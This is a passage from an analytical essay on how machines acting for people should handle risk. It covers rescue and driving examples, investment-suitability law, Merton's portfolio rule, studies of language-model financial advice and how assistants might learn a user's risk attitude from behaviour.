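
Now suppose a designer has to fix one rule for 100 such rescues, each independent of the others. Always going to Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer, since 33 × 3 is 99. The number of successes follows the binomial distribution, so

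P(fewer than 100 saved) = [C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,33)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

where C(100,k) is the number of ways in which exactly k of the 100 rescues can succeed. The chance is 0.04%, well inside the limit of 0.5% that Thoma gives.

| Rescues | Saved at Accident 1 | Average saved at Accident 2 | Chance that Accident 2 saves fewer | What Accident 2 is worth to Kate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
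| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% | 12.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 2.1% | 40.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% | 141.5 |

The average advantage of Accident 2 grows in proportion to the number of rescues, but its spread (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of that number. For one rescue, the average advantage is 0.5 lives and the spread is 1.5, while for a hundred they are 50 and 15.

Kate is as cautious in the bottom row as in the top one. Her risk function values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries, because the chance that both tries beat a given number is the square of the chance that one does. With a hundred rescues, even the worse of two tries saves about 141 people on average. She prefers Accident 2 with as few as three rescues decided at once. So the designer and the coordinator can have the same attitude to risk and still choose differently, because the designer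 is deciding about a hundred rescues and the coordinator about one.

The lane change needs more repetitions because fatal crashes are rare. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, with a 0.14% chance of killing fewer than 250. (Thoma puts this chance below 0.1%, which is slightly too low.) Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with a 0.68% chance of killing more than 250. The chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying is roughly one in 10,000. Even the driver with the square-root weighting would now change lanes, because that driver considers staying as bad as about 312 certain deaths and changing as bad as about 214.

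Thoma concludes that a machine acting for a high-level agent should be risk-neutral in each decision. The number of decisions needed to justify this depends on how large the gamble's average advantage is. In the version with a 34% chance at Accident 2, a hundred rescues are far too few, because gambling every time still saves fewer people than never gambling in 46% of cases. Kate would want about 1,600 such rescues before she gambled, and the chance of doing worse falls below 1% only at around 27,000. A large carmaker may face that many such choices, but a regional rescue service that faces a few a year will not.

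### Samuelson's bet

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept a hundred of them. The rescue case is the same bet with a life in place of each $100. Going to Accident 2 instead of saving one person for certain means saving either two more people or one fewer. The colleague would lose money over a hundred tosses only if he won 33 or fewer, just as the rescue team would save fewer than 100 people only if it succeeded 33 times or fewer.

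Samuelson thought his colleague was confused. Suppose the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse a single toss however much he had won or lost so far. After 99 tosses he would refuse the hundredth, so he must prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. He could avoid this conclusion by admitting that he would accept a single toss if he were richer. Kate avoids it because she values the series as a whole, and her rule doesn't let her value the last toss separately.

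Thoma presented the moral proxy problem in much the same terms in an early abstract, which described people's attitudes to small and large gambles as inconsistent. Thoma argued that this inconsistency violates expected utility theory, but that the theory doesn't identify which attitude should change, which leaves regulators with a dilemma. In the later chapter, Thoma no longer calls anyone inconsistent. The coordinator faces one rescue and the designer faces a hundred, so no single person has to hold both preferences. That seems right, and it means that regulators can't resolve the dilemma by telling coordinators to reason better.

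AI agents may also put ordinary users in the position of Samuelson's colleague. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. The average gain is $125 a toss, and a hundred tosses lose money overall only about 7% of the time. They suggest that if automation lets people make many more such choices, those who stay cautious about each one will fall behind. As in Kate's year of dinners, these repeated choices all belong to one person, who can collect the winnings, whereas the fleet's are spread over many people.

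### When all the copies fail together

All these figures assume that the rescues' outcomes are independent, as Thoma states. Human coordinators in different towns have different training and make different mistakes, but copies of one program share their code and usually their training data. Suppose all 100 rescues depend on the same fact, such as whether the software is right about how long people survive in smoke. If it is right, the teams save 300 people, and if it is wrong, they save nobody. The designer then faces the coordinator's original gamble with a hundred times as many lives at stake.

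The table includes a case in between, with a 10% chance that all 100 rescues share one outcome and a 90% chance that they are independent.

| How the rescues are linked | Average saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Worth to Kate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 150 | 0.04% | 141.5 |
| One-in-ten chance of a shared outcome | 150 | 5% | 129 |
| Always a shared outcome | 150 | 50% | 75 |

A modest chance of a shared error makes a bad total over a hundred times more likely, but it doesn't change Kate's choice. She would go back to Accident 1 only if the chance of a shared outcome were above about 39%. So the objection weakens the claim that risk neutrality is almost certain to do better, but it doesn't by itself make caution the better policy. Designers can also reduce the risk by running several independently built versions of the software, so that one mistake doesn't disable every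 rescue.

An error in the estimated odds that all the machines share is more worrying. Suppose the software estimates a 50% chance of success at Accident 2 and the true chance is 30%. Over a hundred rescues, gambling then saves only 90 people on average, and does worse than the certain rescue about 78% of the time. More repetition makes this shortfall more likely, because good luck averages out as well as bad. In the lane-change case, if the true chance of hitting the other car is above 0.15% instead of the estimated 0.1%, changing lanes kills more people than staying. A designer should therefore allow for errors in the estimates before treating any advantage as certain, especially when it is as small as the one at 34%.

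When machines interact, their results can also stop being independent. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that fast and numerous automated systems often behave in correlated ways, citing sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading. A trading program that tested well alone may still lose heavily when thousands of similar programs sell at once.

### Who gets the average

When assistants take the same gamble for many users, the developer can be nearly certain of the total outcome, but each user gets only the result of their own gamble. If 100,000 people like Kate had assistants that all tried for a table at restaurant A, the developer could be sure that the average evening would be better than if they had all gone to restaurant B, but about half of the users would go without dinner.

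The developer could change this by pooling the results. Kate has a 25% chance of cancelling her flight, and can buy a non-refundable ticket for £100 or a refundable one for £150. A developer with many such customers could buy only non-refundable tickets, charge nothing to those who cancel and charge about £133 to those who travel. Kate would get the protection she wanted for £17 less than the airline's refundable fare, provided the offer didn't make people cancel more often. In that case the fleet's risk neutrality would benefit each cautious user. Without some such arrangement, a developer has no good reason to impose the fleet's attitude to risk on decisions about a person's own dinners, flights or savings.

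Nobody can share out a life in this way, but the case for the risk-neutral rule is stronger in the rescue example. Suppose someone may one day need rescuing and is equally likely to be any of the four victims. Her chance of survival is 25% if the team always goes to Accident 1 and 37.5% if it always goes to Accident 2. Because she will either live or die, she will prefer the higher chance whatever her attitude to risk, even if there is only one rescue. A designer writes the rule before anyone knows who will be in which accident, so it is fair to judge it from the potential victim's position. The coordinator's caution is about how many people she saves that day, which matters less than the victims' chances of living.

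This argument assumes that people are equally likely to be in each position, but on the road they often aren't. Changing lanes reduces the average toll from 300 to 200, but everyone it kills is in another car and would have been safe had the self-driving car stayed in its lane. Someone who often drives and rarely walks could be worse off under the rule. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) likewise argues that an automated car must consider the risk from each road user's perspective. A regulator who only counts deaths could approve software that protects car passengers by endangering a smaller number of cyclists.

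### Responsibility, and the price of each answer

People sometimes have a self-interested reason to accept a common rule. If every owner sets their car to favour its passengers, all of them may be worse off than if every car gave more weight to other people's safety, so each has reason to agree to a mandatory setting. Thoma's two cases are different, because one coordinator's gamble doesn't improve another's. A cautious coordinator gains no safety from the common rule and has to accept a choice she would not have made.

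The best argument Thoma finds for the individual's point of view is that companies and governments should stay neutral where reasonable people disagree, as they do about risk. To stay neutral, they could give each user a risk setting or, if they don't know the user's attitude, adopt Buchak's cautious default. Thoma points out that calling any other policy paternalistic begs the question, since overriding a choice is paternalistic only if the choice was the user's to make, and these choices endanger other people.

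On the other hand, designers determine what happens in thousands of cases. To build cautious cars for cautious owners, they would have to disregard about a hundred extra deaths they could foresee. Luck is also a reason not to blame individuals, since two people may own identical cars and only one of them ever meets somebody stumbling at the roadside.

If machines act for individuals, the combined outcome will almost certainly be worse, and regulators would have to allow this. If machines act for designers or regulators instead, some of their decisions will conflict with what people would choose after careful thought. Governments and technology companies would also control decisions that people used to make for themselves, and owners might stop feeling responsible for what their machines do.

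Clatterbuck and colleagues expect users and developers to share responsibility, but Thoma doubts that sharing it avoids the choice. The two sides can't negotiate a solution until they agree whether the problem is one rescue or a hundred. It also seems unfair to blame users for a decision that makes sense only across the fleet, or to blame designers for the fleet's total if they deferred to users' caution. Users do choose whether to switch the machine on, but Thoma thinks it natural for them to resist responsibility for a policy that is justified only across the fleet.

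The point about negotiation is too strong. A risk-neutral designer wants the rescue team to gamble at any chance above 33%, and Kate wants a chance of at least 58%. They could settle on a threshold of 45% without agreeing on how to frame the problem. But the point about blame still holds, because if the team gambles at 50% and saves nobody, Kate can say she would have made sure of saving one.

Philosophers have published little in direct reply to the chapter. When Thoma summarised the argument in a 2021 article for the London School of Economics, a reader objected that the individual's point of view may give no answer. If a coordinator may reasonably go to either accident, a programmer who consults her judgement still doesn't know which instruction to write. A local authority that runs the centre could respond by choosing the lowest chance of success at which its team should gamble and publishing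 that figure before any accident happens. Residents could then object while the authority could still change it.

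## An investment adviser that asks how much risk the client will take

Unlike a carmaker with a large fleet, an investment adviser can't justify using one attitude to risk for every client, because each client retires on her own savings. Finance is also unusual because the law already requires advisers to find out how much risk a client will accept and to recommend only investments that fit.

### What the law requires an adviser to ask

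In the European Union, this duty comes from Article 25 of MiFID II, the directive on markets in financial instruments. Before a firm recommends an investment or manages a client's money, it must ask about the client's knowledge of investing, their financial situation, "including his ability to bear losses", and their objectives, "including his risk tolerance". Its recommendations must then fit both the client's risk tolerance and their ability to bear losses.

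A more detailed regulation explains how to do this. Britain has kept a version of it, *Section 3 Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*. A firm may not recommend anything if it fails to get the information or if nothing it sells is suitable. It must check that its questionnaires are fit for purpose, that clients are likely to understand them and that the answers are consistent. But it may rely on what clients tell it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. A firm that gives advice through an automated system is just as responsible as one that uses human advisers.

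American law has similar aims. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest of 2019, a broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest. Robo-advisers, automated services that turn a questionnaire into a portfolio, owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Ross and Lo (2026) write in *One Size Fits None* that a core part of that duty is to give advice that suits each client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash.

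On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament rejected a revision of the EU rules by 300 votes to 286, as Arthur Cox's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) reports. The revision, which negotiators had agreed in December 2025, would have kept both risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses in the adviser's assessment of the client, according to the Parliament's *Deal On New Measures To Boost Citizens’ Investments In Financial Markets* (2025). Members can still amend it and vote again, but for now the existing rules apply.

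### Tolerance and capacity

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person is willing to take, and risk capacity is how much loss their circumstances let them bear. Suppose Nate has £30,000 and must pay all of it next spring for a house he has agreed to buy. He is risk-neutral, but his capacity is close to zero, because a 20% fall would leave him £6,000 short. Kate also has £30,000. She has a secure job and won't touch the money for 25 years, so she could lose half of it without changing how she lives, but she is unwilling to risk that. An adviser who follows MiFID should not recommend an aggressive portfolio to either of them.

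A limit based on capacity seldom overrides a client who has thought the matter through. Nate is risk-neutral about how well things go for him, which is different from being risk-neutral about pounds. Once he counts the loss of the house, he won't want his deposit in stocks. If he still insists on stocks, he has probably overlooked something.

### From an attitude to a portfolio

The economist Robert Merton showed in 1969 how to turn an attitude to risk into a portfolio. Suppose a client divides her savings between stocks and a safe asset. Let w be the share in stocks, μ the expected excess return (how much more stocks pay than the safe asset on average) and σ the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of yearly returns. Her risk aversion γ measures how fast an extra pound loses value to her as she gets richer. Holding stocks is then worth approximately this much to her each year, as a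 sure return on top of the safe one:

w·μ − ½·γ·w²·σ²

The gain rises in proportion to w and the cost of the risk rises with its square, so the first pounds in stocks are worth more than they cost. She should go on adding stocks until one more pound costs as much as it gains, which happens when μ = γ·w·σ². Therefore

share in stocks = μ / (γ·σ²)

If stocks have an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, a client with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 77% of their savings in stocks, and a client with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 31%. A client whose risk aversion is below about 1.5 should hold only stocks. An adviser that maximised only expected return would put every client's savings entirely in stocks, and would borrow to buy more if it could.

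Under Merton's assumptions, the best share of wealth to hold in stocks doesn't depend on the client's age or how long she will invest. Age matters because future wages count as part of her wealth. Suppose a woman of 30 with a risk aversion of 5 has £20,000 in savings, and her future earnings are worth £500,000 today and are about as safe as a bond. She should hold 31% of the combined £520,000 in stocks, or about £160,000. That is more than she has saved, so she should put all her savings in stocks. When she retires and has no wages to come, she should hold only 31% of her savings in stocks. Her attitude to risk hasn't changed, but her capacity to take it has fallen because she can no longer make up a loss by working.

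Many firms offer a few model portfolios instead of calculating a share for each client. Clatterbuck and colleagues would call such a menu an off-the-shelf tool. The invented menu below uses the same figures for stocks, adds a safe return of 2% and assumes that returns follow a bell curve. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return in the worst 5% of years.

| Portfolio | In stocks | Average return | Average of the worst 5% of years | Risk aversion it fits exactly |
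|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20% | 3.0% | −4.4% | 7.7 |
| Balanced | 50% | 4.5% | −14.1% | 3.1 |
| Growth | 80% | 6.0% | −23.7% | 1.9 |

A client with a risk aversion of 5 wants 31% in stocks, which none of the three portfolios offers. The conservative portfolio costs her the equivalent of only 0.1% a year in sure return. The growth portfolio would cost her almost 2% a year, and she would rather own no stocks than hold it. The cost of a wrong share is ½·γ·σ² times the square of the error, so it is low for small errors but rises quickly as they grow. Three well-spaced portfolios can therefore serve most people adequately, as long as the adviser puts each client in the right one.

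### What language models recommend

About half of adults in the United States and Britain say they have used a language model for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). MiFID's duties apply to investment firms, and someone who asks a general chatbot where to put her savings may get the names of funds without the checks a firm would have to make.

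Ross and Lo tested whether such advice depends on a client's whole profile. They invented 1,000 profiles in which age, income, savings, debts, investment horizon and risk tolerance varied almost independently, and had four OpenAI models divide each client's money among twenty products. They fitted a simpler statistical model to the recommendations to see which facts about a client best predicted them. For the share in stocks, stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and between 54% and 69% with three versions of GPT-5.4. Having the models search the web first changed these figures by less than ten percentage points. Ross and Lo use the term "heuristic collapse" for this pattern, in which models given a whole profile base their advice mostly on one part of it.

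It can be reasonable for one fact to dominate. Under Merton's formula, the portfolios of two retired clients who face the same market should differ only because of their risk aversion. The legal problem would be neglecting clients' capacity to bear losses, which is hard to detect from an average over 1,000 profiles. A model might sensibly recommend no stocks for the few clients with large debts and no savings, and this would barely change the average.

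*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rumpf and colleagues found a language model about three times as sensitive to a client's declared risk tolerance as human advisers, whether professional or lay. The model's greater sensitivity may be an advantage. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024) describes an experiment in which professionals' recommendations also depended on their own risk aversion and income, so a client could get a cautious portfolio because her adviser was risk-averse.

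To study the advice ordinary people get when they ask in their own words, Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write to a chatbot about their finances. They also simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from the age of 22. On average, the advice put about 65% of savings in stocks, and the share declined after about age 45. In a standard economic model of lifetime saving, a risk aversion of 5.3 came closest to producing this advice. Merton's formula, with the figures used above, would give a person with that risk aversion only 29% in stocks. The lifetime model also counts future wages and state pensions, which explains much of the gap.

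Only 40% of the respondents mentioned their attitude to risk when they asked about investing. The model's advice also seems to depend on who is asking. Prompts written by women led to about three percentage points less in stocks over a working life than prompts written by men, and to about 4% less wealth at 60. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took the prompts that gave no clue to the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. In a single year, the female label lowered the recommended share of diversified stocks by 0.54 percentage points, and differences in what men and women wrote lowered it by a further 0.96. Those differences in writing may reflect real differences in attitude to risk, but the effect of the label can't, because the same prompt got a slightly more cautious portfolio when it was randomly labelled as a woman's.

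The advice also let portfolios drift, because GPT-5.2 tended to tell people where to put new savings and to leave the old ones alone. If a client puts half her money in stocks and half in bonds, and stocks then double while bonds stay flat, two thirds of her money is in stocks. Over time, the risk people carried depended on market movements as well as on how much risk they had been willing to accept.

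It is harder to say whether language models are too cautious. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models in one study recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 over 20 years. A lower return does not prove the advice was bad, since some clients would gladly accept it in exchange for safety. Stronger evidence against the advice is that the extra caution did little to reduce volatility in the long term, so clients would give up returns for little added safety. However, the human advisers' fees erased much of their advantage.

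Clients may not notice when advice suits them poorly. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, found that users trusted an AI adviser more and were more satisfied with it when it had an extroverted manner, although its advice was worse.

### The same client, asked twice

If advice depends so heavily on one answer, it matters whether people would give that answer again. The Survey of Consumer Finances, run by the US Federal Reserve, asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 to choose one of four statements about financial risk, from being unwilling to take any to taking substantial risks for substantial returns. Bakshi and colleagues found that, in the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different statement the second time. The average answer barely moved, although the financial crisis fell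 between the two interviews and some people had surely changed their minds. In a study in Basel and Berlin, with no crisis in the six months between the questions, 36% of 171 people changed their answer by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

In an October 2026 preprint, the independent researchers Bakshi and colleagues used these repeated answers to test seven language models from five companies. They described 800 of the American households, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets, to each model twice. The two descriptions of a household gave the same age, education, income and wealth, and differed only in the answer about risk, which was from 2007 in one and 2009 in the other. The model replied with the percentage of financial assets to hold in stocks. The table shows how far that figure moved on average, in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers sent the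 same description twice for each of the first 200 households.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

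So the changes in the advice come from the client's answer and hardly at all from randomness in the models. Rewording the request made little difference, while the Basel and Berlin answers moved the advice by 11 to 18 points. Choukhmane and colleagues found more randomness when they repeated a request, with a typical standard deviation of 6.5 points in the stock share, but their model wrote free-form advice that a second model had to turn into numbers.

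Under Merton's approximation, holding 30 percentage points too much or too little in stocks is as bad for a client with a risk aversion of 5 as losing about 0.7% a year in sure return. If the right share lies halfway between the two recommendations, each is 15 points off and the equivalent loss is only about 0.2% a year. Bakshi and colleagues measured recommendations, not outcomes. They don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone, and they don't claim that the models give worse advice than people do.

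Another test paired each of 100 household descriptions with every answer to the risk question, from 0 to 10. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. At 10, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those 60 and over. This partly answers Ross and Lo's worry, because the models recommend a smaller share in stocks to risk-tolerant clients who have little time to recover from a loss. But wealth made almost no difference to how much the advice changed with the client's answer.

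The lower ceiling for older clients also means that advice to younger clients can change more. In the main test, it moved by 20 points for clients under 40 and by 10 points for those aged 60 and over. The younger clients also changed their answers more often.

### How far to discount the answer

Because answers are unreliable, an adviser could give each one less weight. Psychologists have a standard way of calculating how much less, called classical test theory, which treats an answer as the person's true attitude plus random error. If the attitude stays the same and the errors are unrelated, two answers from one person have only the attitude in common. The correlation between people's first and second answers, ρ, is then the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude. In the American panel, ρ was 0.47.

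The adviser also knows the client's age, income and wealth, which predict some of the answer without asking. Their share of the variation, R², was 0.21. Of every 100 units of variation in answers, then, 47 come from attitude and 53 from error, and the known facts already account for 21 of the 47. That leaves 26 units of attitude and 53 of error, 79 in all, so the weight that the unpredicted part of an answer deserves is

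λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

Suppose the facts about a client suggest level 2 on the four-level scale and she chooses level 3. The best estimate of her attitude is then 2.33. If she chooses level 4 the next time, the estimate rises by a third of a level, and the advice should move only a third as far as it would if her answer were perfectly accurate.

To test whether the models already make some discount of this kind, Bakshi and colleagues added a note saying that answers to the question were very reliable. Five of the seven models responded almost exactly as strongly without the note as with it. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77% as strongly, where the theory would recommend 33%. By this measure, the advice moved between 2.4 and 3.3 times as much as it should have.

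That multiple adds little to the finding that the models don't discount clients' answers, since any adviser who takes an answer at face value will overshoot by 1/0.33, or about three times. It also depends on the assumption, which nobody can check, that the note shows how a model would treat a client's true attitude, and it counts every real change of mind as error. If the answers were much more reliable than the panel suggests, with ρ at 0.8, six models would still overshoot by 30% to 50%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right. None of this affects the measured swings in the table.

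### A warning and a question

Bakshi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, adding a line that told the models that answers to the question were not very reliable and that about four people in ten choose a different statement two years later. For six models, this reduced the average swing by 4 to 9 points. But clients who had said they would take no financial risk now got 22% in stocks on average instead of 4%, while the share in stocks fell by 6 to 8 points for those at the two most daring levels. The models had moved everyone towards a generic middle, relying mostly on age, when under the theory they should have moved each client towards what her own circumstances predict.

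If a client meant it when she told her adviser that she was not willing to take any risk, 22% is a large departure from her answer. With the figures used for the model portfolios, she would lose an average of about 5% of her savings in the worst twentieth of years.

Asking more questions might help. If an adviser averaged the answers to three equally good questions with unrelated errors, the 53 units of error would fall to about 18, and the average would deserve a weight of 0.60 instead of 0.33. The three extra questions that Bakshi and colleagues tried, about particular investments, didn't meet those conditions. They made the advice more cautious but no steadier relative to how much it differed between people. ESMA plans to make suitability checks less complex, according to The Brussels Times' *EU watchdog targets retail investor barriers, from complex rules to hidden fees*. If that means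 fewer questions about risk, advisers will have to rely on each answer more than its accuracy justifies.

Asking the client about the discrepancy was the remedy that worked. For 200 households, the researchers wrote scripts in which the client's new answer differed by one level from her previous one. The adviser asked whether this reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version, the client replied that she had misunderstood and that her old answer still held, so an adviser should ignore the new one. In the other, she replied that she had changed her mind, so an adviser should follow the new answer.

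| Method | Movement after a mistaken answer | Response kept after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Add the warning | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask the client | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning halves the model's response to a mistake and to a change of mind alike, because the model can't tell them apart, although the client can. The test was easier than real use would be, since the researchers supplied the question and the scripted clients replied immediately and clearly. Real clients will often say they aren't sure. New clients have no earlier answer to compare, and a client who misreads the statements the same way each time will never trigger the question.

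The law also doesn't clearly require anyone to ask. A client's answer isn't manifestly inaccurate just because it differs from the one they gave two years ago, so a firm can probably rely on it. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that a suitability assessment should report how much the recommendation would change if the client answered again. That seems right, and it would cost little, since their main audit and its checks came to about $98 in fees.

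### Correcting a client or overriding her

A client may also give a steady answer that conflicts with what she wants in the long run. Suppose Kate is saving for retirement in 25 years, values every pound equally, and has her usual risk function, r(p) = p². If she judges her savings one year at a time, a pound in stocks is worth about 5% less to her than a pound in the safe asset, so she should own no stocks. But it is worth about 1.8 times as much if she judges her savings by what she will retire on, and then she should own only stocks. As with her dinners, the best choice depends on the period she considers, and here it switches from the safe asset to stocks at a little over five years.

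The adviser should not assume that the long view is correct and act on it. On the same assumptions, stocks have about a 43% chance of doing worse than the safe asset over one year and about a 17% chance over 25 years, but when they do fall behind over 25 years, they can fall much further behind. A client who fits Merton's formula would be right to want the same share in stocks at any horizon, so an adviser who tells everyone that time makes stocks safe is wrong about some of them. Kate may also find it miserable to watch her savings fall. If she would sell everything after the first bad year, she would not get the returns that make a portfolio look best over 25 years.

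The adviser can show her both calculations, ask which period she cares about, and show her what her caution costs. Suppose she saves £6,000 a year and wants £250,000. The safe asset, at 2%, will give her about £192,000. With 40% in stocks she would reach the goal on average, though she could fall well short. She could instead stay out of stocks and save another £150 a month, retire later, or make do with less. An adviser that treats the goal as fixed and her caution as a mistake rules out most of these options, even though she may care more about safety than about the last £58,000.

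An adviser corrects a client if it gives her new information and then follows her new answer, but overrides her if it changes the portfolio when her answer hasn't changed. By that test, the warning led the adviser to override the most cautious clients, though it may have been accurate for some of them. A statistical discount also overrides a client if she is never told about it. If she really is at level 1 but her age and income suggest level 2, the adviser would treat her as less cautious than she is, however sincerely she answered. The discount is defensible as a starting point for a client who has answered once, provided that the adviser tells her about it and lets her refuse it. Once she has understood the odds and confirmed her answer, there is little reason to discount it.

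A market crash is the hardest case because the clarifying question may not work. A client who has just lost a quarter of her savings and wants to sell will sincerely say that she has changed her mind deliberately. Fear isn't a reason to ignore her, any more than it was for the patient deciding about surgery. But she could have agreed in a calm year that the adviser would wait a month and ask again before selling everything, so the delay would be her own decision. If she still wants to sell after the month, the adviser should sell.

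An adviser has more right to refuse when a client wants more risk than she can afford. MiFID forbids a firm to recommend such a portfolio, but she may still own one. She can order ordinary shares and many funds on her own initiative, and the firm only has to tell her that it hasn't checked whether they are appropriate for her. If an adviser manages the account for her, she can't use this route to avoid a decision she dislikes, and she may not know about a change unless the adviser reports it.

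## Learning a person's attitude to risk from what they do and say

An investment adviser has to rely on what clients say about risk, and many clients give different answers when asked again. A machine that works alongside someone can also observe what they do. An assistant that sees every restaurant a user books, or a car that records every gap its driver leaves in traffic, might learn without asking how much risk that person accepts.

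The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, which scores outcomes, and searches for the behaviour that scores highest. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would make a person's behaviour sensible. The system can then use that function to act in situations where it has never seen the person choose. But the inference requires an assumption about how people's goals lead to their behaviour, and most versions assume that people maximise the average reward, perhaps with random mistakes.

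Suppose Kate's assistant has watched her choose between restaurants A and B on many evenings, and she tries A only if the chance of a table is above 67%. If the assistant assumes that she is risk-neutral, it will infer that A is worth about 1.5 times as much to her as B. In fact A is worth 2.2 times as much, and she needs such a high chance of a table because she is cautious. The assistant will still predict her choices perfectly on evenings like these. But suppose that a dinner at B is worth £20 to her, and A starts to sell guaranteed tables for £15 more than B charges. Kate would pay up to £24 more, but the assistant will turn the table down because it thinks A is worth only about £10 more to her than B.

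### Two people who look the same

A better assistant would allow for caution, but it would also have to work out which kind of caution it was seeing. The person whose utility is the square root of money and the miser with r(p) = p² agree on every gamble that pays one prize or nothing, so a million such gambles would teach the machine nothing about which of them it is watching. It needs gambles whose worse result is more than zero. For an even chance of £100 or £36, the certainty equivalents are

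Square-root utility: (0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √36)² = (5 + 3)² = 64

Miser: 36 + 0.25 × (100 − 36) = 52

Offered a sure £58 instead of the gamble, the first person would still gamble and the miser would take the £58. A machine with the wrong model of either person will choose wrongly for them, and they will lose the equivalent of £6.

The machine could learn the difference from gambles of the second sort, though slowly if people choose inconsistently. Suppose each person picks the option they prefer about 65% of the time when it is £6 better. If the machine started by treating the two people as equally likely, it would need about 16 of these choices, on average, to reach 95% confidence about which one was choosing.

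Common tests of risk attitude can miss the difference too. In Holt and Laury's list of ten choices, the person with square-root utility and the miser would both choose the safe option in the first six rows and switch to the risky one in the seventh. An assistant that gave its user this test could measure her caution but still couldn't determine what to do about the £58.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, proved a related result for people who make several choices in a row. Even if the machine already knows the rewards and the person maximises the expected utility of their total, two different utility functions can both fit everything the person does in one environment but imply entirely different behaviour once the odds or the payoffs change. Only one utility function would fit if the machine could see all the person's best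 choices in every possible environment of a given size. No machine will see that much, but the proof suggests that a machine can learn more from a few choices of different kinds than from a long record of similar ones. The proof's assumptions also exclude the miser, since they allow for caution only through utility.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish the ambiguity that remains when several reward functions fit the same behaviour from the error caused by a wrong model of how people behave. They think no simple model can fully capture how people's preferences lead to their behaviour.

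Simple models leave out what has already happened to the person. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of someone who can take €50 for certain or gamble on getting €150 or nothing. Many people would take the €50 if they had won nothing so far, but might gamble if they already had €1,000. When they asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step game, 10 gave answers that depended on their earlier winnings. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that choices depend only on the present situation, so it would treat these people as inconsistent. Imaginary choices described by 15 colleagues are weak evidence about people in general, but an assistant should at least expect Kate to take different risks after a good month.

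### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Early work on inferring caution from driving drew on a family of rules called coherent risk measures. The best known is CVaR, the average over the worst cases. For a cost Z that varies continuously,

CVaR at level α = E[Z | Z ≥ v]

where v is the cost that Z has a chance α of reaching or exceeding. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case. It is also a special case of Buchak's rule, with linear utility and a risk function that stays at 0 until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1.

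Suppose a driver is following a car that has a 30% chance of braking hard. Following closely leads to a loss of 10 if the car brakes and 1 if it doesn't, while hanging back always leads to a loss of 5. The average loss from following closely is 3.7, so a risk-neutral driver follows closely. A driver who goes by CVaR at 50% averages over only the worst half of the cases, which consists of the 30% in which the car brakes and another 20% in which it doesn't. The average loss from following closely is then (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 1)/0.5 = 6.4, so this driver hangs back.

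The driver gets the same figure by averaging over all cases but treating the chance of braking as 60%, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. Every coherent risk measure works this way, taking a set of possible probabilities and using whichever gives the worst average outcome. A machine can therefore learn how cautious someone is by finding the set of probabilities that best explains their driving.

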